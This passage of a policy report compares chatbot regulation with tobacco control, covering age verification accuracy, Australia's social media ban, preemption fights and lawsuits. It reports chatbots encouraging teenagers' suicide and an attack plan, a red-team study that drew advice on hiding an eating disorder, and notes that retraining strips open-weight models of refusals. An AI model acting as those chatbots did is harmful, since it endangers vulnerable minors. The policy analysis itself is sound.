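Courts have ruled less consistently on social media laws. In April 2025, two months before *Paxton*, a federal judge permanently blocked Ohio's law requiring a parent's consent for children under 16 to open accounts. That August the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In 2026 courts issued conflicting rulings on the Ohio law and on a Nebraska law that requires parental consent for all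 minors. The CHATBOT Act's consent rule would raise much the same constitutional question.

Courts must also decide whether a chatbot's replies are speech. In the Setzer case, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the replies. Judge Anne Conway wrote in May 2025 that she was not yet ready to treat the output as speech, and she let most of the lawsuit proceed. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could consider the question.

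If the replies do count as speech, courts will probably not treat all 12 of New York's categories the same way. The rule on sexually explicit material is closest to the law in *Paxton*. The limit on reusing personal information resembles a privacy law and may not depend on what the chatbot says. The bans on opinions and flattery look more like the law in *Brown*, because they restrict ordinary speech that has never been illegal to share with children. So does the rule against posing as a human character, which could stop a chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln for a history student.

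New York could answer that it is regulating how a product behaves, and that no person is expressing an opinion when a chatbot claims to have one. That argument is strongest when a chatbot tells a child it is alive, since that is false and can mislead the child, and weaker for a role-play that the student asked for and understands. Under the law, if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, so the state could lose the rule on flattery and keep the one on self-harm.

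## Checking age online and at a shop counter

Laws that keep minors from chatbots rely on software to check age, as a shop clerk does for tobacco. The software can usually tell a child from an adult of 30, but it makes many mistakes with people within two or three years of the limit. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s has had a limited effect so far, mainly because platforms have not checked many children's ages. Three months after the ban began, half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age.

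### What the seller can see

A shop clerk asks for identification if a customer looks young, then compares the photograph with the customer's face and checks the birth date. Customers who are obviously older don't have to show identification. The FDA's 2010 rule required clerks to check anyone under 27, nine years above the minimum age at the time, which left a wide margin for misjudging a customer's age.

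| | Shop counter | Online service |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes through a check | Customers who look young | Every user, by some method |
| What the seller sees | A face and a card together | A typed date, an uploaded image or a pattern of use |
| What the seller keeps | Usually nothing | An account record, and sometimes the evidence of age |
| How often | At each purchase | Often once |
| After a refusal | The customer has to find another shop | The user may be able to try again at once |
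| Later use by other people | Until the pack runs out | For as long as the account stays open |

Online checks also involve more parties than checks at a shop counter. Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, describe a typical document check in which the user supplies the document, a verification company validates it, and the service decides whether to let the user in. In the 85 publications they reviewed, researchers rarely identified who is responsible when a check wrongly excludes a child or what the child can do about it, whereas a customer wrongly refused in a shop can at least dispute the decision with the clerk.

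### Four kinds of age check

Ma and colleagues found that people use the term "age verification" for anything from a passport check to a typed birth date. A typed date is easy to fake, so recent laws tend to require a stronger check.

In a document check, the user photographs an identity card and software checks whether it is genuine. Many services also ask for a selfie and compare it with the photograph on the card, which makes a borrowed card harder to use. A document check is the most precise method because the card shows a birth date, but it doesn't work for adults who have no card or don't want to upload one.

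Face-based estimation uses a model trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. The model analyzes features such as skin texture and bone structure, then gives an estimated age or a yes or no. It doesn't need to identify the person. A few companies estimate age from a voice or from hand movements instead, but those methods are less developed.

Services can also infer age from behaviour. OpenAI introduced this method in ChatGPT in January 2026. The company's model considers the account's age, when the user is active, how usage changes and the user's stated age. If the model judges that someone is probably under 18, ChatGPT applies extra restrictions, which an adult can remove by sending a selfie to a verification company. Most users never have to do anything, and the service can keep checking after sign-up, so it might notice when a parent's account passes to a child. But a new account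 offers little behaviour to judge, and a teacher who spends every evening on algebra homework may look like a student.

The remaining approach moves the check to the app store or the device. Texas passed a law requiring app stores to verify age and obtain parental consent, and from 2027 California will require operating system makers to tell apps a user's age bracket. A family could then establish a child's age once, and each app would learn only the bracket. But a bracket attached to a device describes whoever set it up, so it may be wrong for a child using a shared tablet or an older brother's old phone.

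### How often face estimates are wrong

Before its social media ban began, Australia's government paid for a trial of more than 60 technologies from 48 companies. It then announced that age assurance was "practical and achievable" (*Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*). The detailed results for estimating age from faces are less encouraging. The table shows how well tools from six companies judged whether someone was at least 16, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025).

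| True age | Share judged to be 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |
| 21 and over | 99% |

The age-estimation tools passed almost three-quarters of the 15-year-olds, whom the law was meant to exclude, and turned away about one in seven of the 16-year-olds, whom it was meant to admit. Their estimates for these two groups were off by nearly three years on average, so they could hardly tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. The testers left out two companies whose tools did consistently badly at this age limit, and including them would have made the results worse. The share of 16-year-olds wrongly refused is 13.9 percent in the trial report's table but 8.5 percent in its text.

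The testers' answer is a buffer, much like the FDA's rule for clerks. A service with a minimum age of 18 might admit anyone who appears to be 21 or older, refuse anyone who appears to be under 15, and ask everyone in between for another proof of age. In the trial, wrongful admissions for a limit of 16 became rare only when the service required an estimated age of about 19 or 20. Most 16- and 17-year-olds would then need another proof of age, and many of them have no driver's license.

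The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests a similar policy called Challenge-25, in which anyone who appears to be under 25 needs further proof of age. It runs companies' algorithms on millions of official photographs, including those from visa applications, border crossings and arrests. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, which NIST updated in August 2025. The best algorithm judged 1.9 percent of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, and the worst judged 52 percent to be that old. Raising the threshold to 28 cut these mistakes to 0.5 percent for the best algorithm and 26 percent for the worst, but also meant challenging more adults.

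Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate under Challenge-25 in NIST's May 2026 update was 1.7 percent, plus or minus one percentage point. A law that requires only "age estimation" could therefore produce a good check or a nearly useless one, depending on which product a company buys.

The algorithms are also more likely to overestimate the age of children in some groups, who would get less protection from the same law. In the August 2025 results, one of the more accurate algorithms, from the company Innovatrics, judged 17 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or older, but none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. A newer algorithm, which the company Cognitec submitted in April 2026, classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as over 18, according to Biometric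 Update's *From phrenology to performance data*.

Estimating age is easier in some ways with NIST's photographs than with photographs taken at home. Nobody in NIST's photographs was trying to look older, and Hanaoka and colleagues did not test make-up or disguises. Most of the algorithms they first tested did worst on border photographs, which are taken with webcams and more often show people with their heads turned. A teenager's selfie in a dim bedroom is probably more like a border photograph than a visa photograph.

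### Why so many of the people flagged are adults

Even an accurate age-checking tool will wrongly flag many adults if most of a service's users are adults. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has one million users, including 100,000 minors, and the tool flags 90 percent of the minors and 5 percent of the adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and miss 10,000. It would also flag 45,000 of the 900,000 adults, so a third of the 135,000 people flagged would be adults.

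Adults make up a larger share of the people flagged when fewer of a service's users are minors. If only 20,000 of the million users were minors, the same tool would catch 18,000 of them and wrongly flag 49,000 adults, so 73 percent of the people flagged would be adults.

A 5 percent error rate for adults is lower than the rates for Entrust's algorithm in the May 2026 NIST results. The algorithm failed to pass 6.0 percent of eligible females and 12.8 percent of eligible males. Biometric Update described these false negative rates as the lowest and second-lowest so far.

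A company can adjust the tool to flag fewer adults, but it will then miss more minors. How much the false flags matter depends mostly on how easily adults can prove their age. In a shop, a 25-year-old who looks 17 shows an ID card and leaves with the cigarettes. If 45,000 wrongly flagged adults can correct the mistake as easily, each will lose about a minute. If they have to upload a passport to a company they have never heard of, some will accept the children's version and others will switch to a service that doesn't require ID.

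### What happened in Australia

Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Neither children nor their parents face a penalty. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, says in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* that platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December. Meta (2026) says it had removed more than 750,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram by the end of June.

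Surveys of children show a much smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4 percent just before the ban to 42.1 percent three months into it. About seven in ten of those who had an account beforehand still had one. The counts of removed accounts could still be right, because a child who loses one account may have others or open a new one.

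The regulator asked the children who still had accounts how they had kept them. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason for still having an account | Share of children |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for proof of age | 50.2% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% |
| Another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
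| A parent helped | 10.9% |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| A VPN | 7.4% |

VPNs (virtual private networks) were one of the rarer ways around Australia's ban, probably because most children didn't need them. Critics could reasonably have expected them to be common, since a VPN can route a user's traffic through a country with no age limit and make the user appear to be there. Parents, the online equivalent of an older friend who buys cigarettes, were also a fairly minor source of access.

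Some platforms that checked age let children keep trying, whereas a teenager refused by a shop clerk has to go to another shop. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reported that under-16s had been able to repeat the same check until the result was 16 or over. The trial's tools passed 38 percent of 13-year-olds. If each attempt were independent, a 13-year-old who tried three times would have about a 77 percent chance of passing, based on the unrounded pass rate. The true chance is lower because the child's face stays the same, but better lighting or a different expression can change the estimate.

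Later surveys found little sign of improvement by mid-2026. In a study reported in Stanciuc's *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (2026), 85 percent of those aged 12 to 15 were still using social media six months into the ban. The study attributed this to platforms' reliance on self-declared ages, according to Moon's *Australia's social media ban may not be that effective, study finds* (2026). In a commercial survey, only 31 percent of children had ever had their age checked by face scan, and nearly half of those said they had passed as over 16 (AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026)).

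The law restricts accounts but not viewing, so usage figures make the ban look weaker than it was. A 12-year-old who watches YouTube without logging in has not evaded the ban. In the regulator's survey, use of restricted platforms with or without an account fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, and most of the children who lost all their accounts kept using the platforms without one. Similarly, a law covering only chatbot accounts would do little if a service also let people chat without signing in.

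iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reported that the Australian government defended the ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages. Many teenagers drink despite the age limit, but few people think shops should therefore be allowed to sell them alcohol. However, a drinking age works only if sellers ask for proof of age, and half of the Australian children with accounts said at least one platform hadn't asked them for it. This is more like cigarette sales to American teenagers in the late 1980s, when most states had an age limit but hardly any enforced it.

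Enforcement may improve. In March 2026 the regulator said it was investigating possible violations and criticized several practices, including weak barriers to new accounts (eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*). Those investigations were still under way when it published the survey. To win a penalty in court, it must prove that a platform did not take "reasonable steps", given their likely cost and effectiveness.

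The ban seemed to change what children thought was normal. The share who agreed that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. But the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. Some children may have started hiding their use, which would make it harder for parents to notice if something was wrong.

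### Where people go when a site checks

Age checks on pornography sites have been in force for longer and in more places. After Louisiana and other states required them, some users turned to VPNs and others to sites that ignored the law, where minors might find more extreme material than before. Sites that did not comply also gained many British visitors in the month after the United Kingdom began enforcing age checks. Both findings come from Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), whose contributors are sceptical of such laws.

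These shifts don't show that the laws failed, because traffic figures don't separate 15-year-olds from adults who didn't want to upload a driver's license, and they don't count the teenagers who gave up. In Australia, the share of children using Pinterest, which the regulator, eSafety, had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent in three months, but eSafety cautions that the rise may be ordinary fluctuation.

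Substitution could do more harm with chatbots than with cigarettes, since one brand of cigarettes is much the same as another. A teenager who leaves a large company's chatbot may end up on an offshore companion app that lacks the company's crisis referrals and limits on sexual content. An age limit that covers only the best-known companies could therefore make some of the most determined users less safe, even if it protects most of the others.

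### Models with no counter

An open-weight model has no point of sale where anyone could check age. Once its developer has published the file, anyone can copy it and pass it on, and the developer can't see who is using it or withdraw it. Unlike cigarettes from a friend, a copied model doesn't run out. A website that offers the file could ask visitors for their age, but another site can post the same file without asking.

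The developer's safeguards may not stay in place either, because a user can retrain an open-weight model to drop its refusals or play a romantic partner, then share the altered version. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, an article by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, points out that open-source developers have little control over what others do with their models. It argues that making them liable for every later use would drive out small teams and leave the field to companies that can afford lawsuits.

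A law can still cover many of the services built on open-weight models. A company that runs such a model on its own servers and offers it as a companion app can check ages just as OpenAI can. An app store can also refuse an app that contains a model and has no age check. Neither measure covers a private copy on a person's own computer. Few teenagers probably bother with one while free chatbots are easily available, but stricter checks would give them a reason to, and the models that run on ordinary computers are improving quickly.

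### The privacy objection

To keep out minors, a service has to determine whether each user is an adult. A shop clerk who glances at an ID card learns that a particular person smokes, but a chatbot company that holds a passport scan may be able to connect a legal name to months of conversations about illness, debt or an affair. Some adults will therefore avoid those subjects or stop using the chatbot. If the company infers age from behaviour instead, most people won't have to show a passport, but the company will have to study how they use the product.

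The data can also leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers who attacked a contractor might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had been using the photos to review appeals about age.

Companies reply that an age check need not leave a record. Most of the face-estimation companies in the Australian trial said they deleted the image after producing a result, and two could process it on the user's device. But the trial also found that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age, according to Biometric Update's *Private effective age verification is possible*. In *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released*, the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia rejected the claim that the technology was "private, efficient and effective", calling it an aspiration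 and not a fact.

A better way to check age online is to ask for proof that reveals nothing else. A trusted organization, such as a bank or a government office, checks someone's birth date once and puts a signed digital token on that person's phone. When a chatbot company asks for proof of age, the phone confirms that its owner is over 18. The company verifies the signature without learning the name or birth date that a shop clerk would see on an ID card. The phone can also use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid token without revealing the token itself, so two services can't compare tokens to discover that they have the same customer.

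Companies already offer simpler versions. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* describes Yoti's reusable tokens, and tokens from One Click Group that stay on one device and unlock only with the owner's face. Such a lock makes a token harder to lend to a teenager than a password, but an adult can still unlock the chatbot and hand over the phone. The tokens also depend on an earlier document check, which excludes people without documents. A face estimate can't replace that check because, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme, it is too uncertain to support a lasting credential. Still, the tokens remove most of the privacy objection, and a legislature that requires age checks has good reason to require companies to accept tokens.

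### Sending in test accounts

Governments learned how many shops sold tobacco to minors by sending minors in to buy it. A regulator could test chatbots the same way by recruiting teenagers with their parents' permission, asking each to open an account and try to reach a restricted feature, and recording who succeeded. It could use automated accounts to test typed birth dates cheaply, but it would need real teenagers to test face checks.

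The testers should behave as real teenagers do, including trying again after a refusal. If a service refuses a 14-year-old twice and then lets her in, the regulator should count one failure of the age limit, not two successes and a failure. The testers should also vary in age and ethnic background, since an average can hide a check that works badly for some of them. If 40 of 400 testers got in, the regulator could report a failure rate of 10 percent, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

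Adults should take the test too, to show how many the service wrongly restricts, which tobacco inspections had little need to measure. Testing a service that infers age from behaviour might require accounts with several weeks of ordinary teenage use, because a new account would test only the default settings. Testers should use their own phones at home, or the company might recognize the test accounts and treat them more strictly, as clerks may have learned to spot the volunteers. Despite these complications, a regulator could test every large chatbot company several times a year, because there are far fewer of them than the roughly one million shops that sold tobacco in 1992.

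Parts of this have already happened. The Australian trial used school students and mystery shoppers to test age-estimation tools, though not the checks that any particular chatbot runs. In 2025 researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and obtained advice on getting drunk and hiding an eating disorder. They tested what the chatbot would tell a supposed child who was already using it, but not how well an age check would have stopped a real child from using it. Ma and colleagues found a similar split in academic research, where studies of regulated products such as tobacco audit what sellers do, while studies of face estimation mostly evaluate the algorithm. Evaluating the algorithm doesn't show whether a platform that bought it ever uses it to check anyone's age.

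Test accounts would also ease the conflict between privacy and enforcement. A regulator that relies on companies' records has to make them keep evidence of each user's age, but one that uses its own testers can let them delete it. Similarly, tobacco inspectors never needed shops to keep copies of customers' ID cards.

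## Federal override, industry drafting and lawsuits, 2025 and 2026

In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs and stopped states from requiring stronger ones. As of early December 2026, it has not passed a comparable law for AI. President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order, and members of Congress have proposed overriding some of them, but most of the proposals would spare state laws that protect children. The closest parallel to the 1965 law is in state legislatures, where Google has backed chatbot bills with exemptions that could benefit it. Families and states are also suing chatbot companies, which could lose even if they gave every notice the law requires.

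### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI and, until Congress enacts one, pressures states through lawsuits and funding conditions. The attorney general must set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state laws, and states that have them lose access to part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. The order uses the threat of lost funding to discourage states from regulating, while Congress used the same kind of threat in 1992 to make states enforce their tobacco age limits.

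The order also tells officials to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws, but not "otherwise lawful" ones on child safety. According to MultiState, this exception cleared the way for both Republican and Democratic states to regulate companion chatbots. But the exception applies only to the proposal for Congress, not to the order's sections on lawsuits and grants. The Commerce Department's list must also include laws that may force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A hostile administration could try to put a chatbot notice law on that list.

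Colorado has already weakened an AI law under pressure. Its 2024 AI Act, which Trump's order criticizes for banning "algorithmic discrimination", drew lawsuits from the Justice Department and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2026, before any court ruled, the state replaced the Act with a law based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado moved from stronger duties to disclosure, the reverse of the label-first sequence. The lawsuits may not fully explain the change, since the legislature had amended the Act before.

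In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. In the 1960s the FTC pushed for stronger cigarette warnings than Congress would accept.

### What the bills in Congress would override

The leading proposal in the House now leaves more power to the states. A draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would set national rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports for developers of the most advanced models. States could not impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers"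 in those three areas, but they could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce their general laws.

On November 19 Trahan called for the bill to become a floor, which would leave more protective state laws in force. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which should help her. Under a floor, a court or agency would have to decide which state laws are more protective, and that is not always obvious. New York's memory rule, for instance, protects a teenager's privacy but may keep the chatbot from detecting a crisis.

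Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft from the Senate talks that would override state AI laws but also create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators had not published a text when these reports appeared in mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

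Among the child-safety bills, the GUARD Act, which awaits a vote of the full Senate, would set a minimum standard that states could exceed. The KIDS Act, which has passed only the House, is more like the 1965 cigarette label because its main chatbot rule requires a mild notice. If it became law with a clause overriding stricter state laws, it would almost exactly repeat the cigarette bargain, in which a mild federal warning blocked stronger state ones. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios that passing something "mediocre or weak" and then preempting the states would be "a nonstarter" for groups like his.

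### Google and the state chatbot bills

In early 2026, legislators in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska considered chatbot bills that closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared the bills with Oregon's law and found three changes that could help companies.

| Subject | What the new bills changed | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
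| Chatbots inside another service | All but Georgia's exempted them | Meta's and Google's chatbots might escape the rules |
| Enforcement | The bills limited victims' lawsuits, and the strictest let only the attorney general act | Less enforcement where that office lacks staff |
| Users' ages | Extra duties applied only if the company knew or was reasonably certain of a user's age (Hawaii), or if a minor held the account (Arizona) | Children who use a chatbot without an account could miss the protections |

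Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and a representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about its role, if any, in shaping the legislation. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". His group thought even Hawaii's wording on age went too far, because it might push companies to check ages or collect more data about users.

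Tech Oversight, a campaign group, alleges in *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* that Google's lobbyists wrote the Colorado bill. The shared wording suggests coordination, but it can't show who wrote the bill. The Colorado Sun reported early on that no company or organization had registered to lobby against it. This fits the allegation, but companies may also not have objected because the bill was mild.

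Colorado's bill required new protections where they were "technically feasible", according to the Miami Herald. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after a chatbot sent her sexually explicit messages, urged the governor to veto it because she thought companies would use that phrase as a loophole. The bill became law and takes effect in January 2027. Jodeh, one of its sponsors, told CBS News that it would protect children for the next year and that legislators could "come back and make things stronger".

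Cigarette labels give reason to doubt this, since Congress has not managed to replace its 1984 warnings. But California and New York both followed their chatbot notices with stricter laws within a year. A weak state law is much easier to strengthen if no higher level of government has blocked changes to it.

Hawaii's bill shows that the industry was not united. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) opposed it and called its definitions "vague and subjective". Bos (2026) testified for NetChoice that the bill's ban on targeted advertising would hurt small companies and concentrate the market among large ones that could absorb the loss. If so, the bill threatened a company of Google's size less than its smaller rivals.

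The governor signed Hawaii's bill in July. According to Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Hawaii's is the only one of the 12 laws without an exception for business chatbots or other narrow uses. Google's support evidently did not guarantee exemptions that companies might have wanted.

Critics of the companies also write bills. In *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law for states, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) borrow wording from existing laws and try to anticipate constitutional challenges. More than 70 organizations endorsed the model, which would treat chatbots as products and set standards for liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). Legislators in Arizona and Vermont introduced versions of it. OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly proposed a California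 ballot measure that critics saw as a way to avoid stricter rules. Since both sides write drafts, a bill's exemptions are better evidence of whom it favors than its authorship is.

### What the lawsuits have done

The table lists some of the main cases and what the plaintiffs allege.

| Date | Who sued | Company | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sewell Setzer's mother | Character.AI | A chatbot encouraged her 14-year-old son's suicide |
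| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents | OpenAI | ChatGPT contributed to their 16-year-old son's suicide |
| January 2026 | Kentucky | Character.AI | The app exposed children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse |
| March 2026 | A father | Google | Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later kill himself |
| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI | ChatGPT advised a gunman before a deadly university shooting |
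| October 2026 | Eight states | OpenAI | ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults |

*Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (Axios, 2026) describes the Google case, and *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) describes Florida's.

According to Public Knowledge, plaintiffs in the chatbot cases make four main legal claims. They argue that the chatbot's design is unreasonably dangerous, that the company knew of the danger and failed to warn users or parents, that it negligently released the product without adequate safety testing, and that it deceived the public by marketing the product as safe for children. Kentucky relied on its existing privacy and deceptive-practices laws, so it did not have to wait for a chatbot law.

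Google and Character.AI settled the Setzer case on undisclosed terms, according to the ABA Journal. A private settlement compensates one family without setting rules for anyone else, whereas the 1998 tobacco settlement publicly bound the major companies to new limits on marketing.

Most of the evidence that has emerged from the Setzer case is the boy's own conversations. According to court documents, he told the chatbot that he wanted a painless death, and it encouraged his efforts to die. These transcripts show what the product did, but the tobacco companies' internal papers were so damaging because they showed what the companies knew. Internal papers usually stay private when a case settles early, though state lawsuits may reveal more. Kentucky's case against TikTok made public the company's own figures on how little its time limit reduced teenagers' use.

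### Whether a notice protects a company

Under California's SB 243, an operator that displays every required notice still has to meet its ordinary duties of care, because the law makes its duties "cumulative" to those under other laws. People injured by a violation can also sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

A notice that a chatbot is not human would not defeat most of the claims. It does not warn a teenager that the chatbot may encourage self-harm, and even a warning does not necessarily excuse a dangerous design. A company could still argue, as the cigarette makers did against Rose Cipollone, that the user knew the risk, but that argument would probably be less persuasive when the user is 14.

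Hawaii's bill, as the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General (2026) quoted it in March, made any violation "an unfair or deceptive act or practice". This clause gives the state grounds to sue a company that breaks the rules, but does not protect a company that follows them. If only the attorney general can enforce a chatbot law, a family cannot win a case just by showing that a company broke that law and that this caused the injury. The family may still be able to sue for negligence, which is harder to prove.

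Utah's law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, comes closer to shielding companies from liability. According to MLex, it gives a company an affirmative defense if it has a detailed safeguard policy, meaning the company can avoid liability by proving that it has one. Such a policy requires more of a company than a notice on the screen.

Federal preemption could protect companies much more broadly. In Cipollone's case, the Supreme Court held that an award of damages can count as a state "requirement". A company could argue that damages for hiding a risk are a "substantive obligation" under the FRONTIER Act. The Act's exception for general laws should preserve most negligence claims, but courts would have to decide how far it reaches. By contrast, at least one House Democrat has a draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans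 To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a national rule argue that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors as Federal Action Remains* (2026) cites a count of 464 state bills since 2025 on chatbot safeguards and on AI in areas such as healthcare. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Even Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington's chatbot law, would prefer national rules for consistency, but says "we can't wait."

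Differing definitions add to companies' costs. Most of the 12 state laws cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". A general assistant could therefore be covered in one state but not another, and its maker would need legal advice to find out. Laws can also overlap within a state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded one trade group's concern that a new chatbot bill, SB 1119, would overlap with SB 243, and another's that the bill's costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups.

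Different rules do not always conflict, though. All 12 laws require a notice that the user is talking to an AI. A company could satisfy the three-hour rules in New York and California by giving minors Washington's hourly reminder everywhere, as long as it added California's suggestion to take a break. Rules would conflict if, for example, another state required chatbots to remember a teenager's suicidal remarks for longer than New York allows.

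A federal floor would leave the patchwork of state laws in place, because states could keep adding stricter rules. Only a ceiling would give companies a single standard, so its strength matters a great deal. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a federal law for minors that would require disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, ban gamified rewards and require a procedure for messages about self-harm. The proposal would restrict some design features but is much narrower than New York's list of 12. If it became a ceiling, New York's children could lose several protections.

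### Where the parallel with 1965 is weak

The cigarette Act barred states from requiring stronger warnings but left them free to limit sales to minors. The FRONTIER Act would similarly restrict what states can demand of developers while leaving states free to protect children. A state could still move from chatbot notices to age limits, though the First Amendment would be its main obstacle.

The lawsuits have also come much sooner. No state sued the tobacco companies to recover its costs until 1994, 30 years after the Surgeon General's report. Kentucky sued Character.AI 15 months after Setzer's mother did. Chatbot companies therefore face lawsuits before they have any federal protection, which weakens their position if they ask Congress for a mild national rule.

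The Senate draft differs most from the 1965 Act because it would let the federal government stop a company from releasing a model, a power that the chatbot laws in New York, California and Washington don't give those states. For models that could help someone build a weapon, blocking release would do far more than any label, because it would cut off access before anyone could misuse them.

But the negotiators were mainly concerned with catastrophes. Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading the talks, said they were about biological and nuclear threats. A power to block dangerous models would do little for a teenager who confides in a chatbot every night. If the final bill also overrode state laws on children and chatbots, children would lose those protections in exchange for safeguards against a different danger. An exception for child safety, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would preserve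 those protections.

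## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Like cigarette companies, chatbot companies profit from frequent use, often by young people, and know more about their products' effects than outsiders do. The products are less alike. The evidence that chatbots harm the average user is much weaker than the evidence against cigarettes was in 1964. Many people also find chatbots useful, and companies can redesign them. Labels and age limits hardly help when AI harms someone who isn't using it, as in a cyberattack. For those harms, the rules on dangerous licensed goods such as pesticides are a closer precedent.

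### The case for the comparison

Moses's *The “Big” Blueprint* makes the most detailed comparison, though mainly with social media. Moses finds close parallels between the lawsuit that 42 attorneys general brought against Meta in October 2023 and the Justice Department's 1999 case against the cigarette companies. In both cases, the companies allegedly pursued young customers, publicly denied risks they privately acknowledged, and made their products hard to give up. Moses also cites an estimate that about 31 percent of social media use comes from habit and a lack of self-control.

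Moses would borrow age restrictions, limits on advertising to young people, warning labels and public education. But Moses doesn't think Congress can simply copy the 2009 tobacco Act, because social media has real benefits and its harms are harder to measure. Moses thinks the Act's most useful lesson is that it set up an office devoted to one kind of product. Moses wants a new agency devoted to social technology and would rely on lawsuits until it exists.

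In *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, Branch, of the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that barring minors from AI companion chatbots would be consistent with existing bans on selling them tobacco and alcohol. Young people judge risks less well than adults, and Branch thinks companies design companions to exploit their need for company. This argument doesn't require companions to be as deadly as cigarettes. States also keep minors out of casinos, even though gambling doesn't cause lung disease.

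Brookings wants the same ban but doesn't mention tobacco. It points out that a new drug takes about nine years to reach the American market and a medical device about seven, because their makers must test them first. Technology companies release a product and wait to see what happens. Treating AI companions as a health matter could shift the burden of proof to the company. Tobacco is a poor precedent for this because outside researchers had to prove the harm after millions of people were already smoking.

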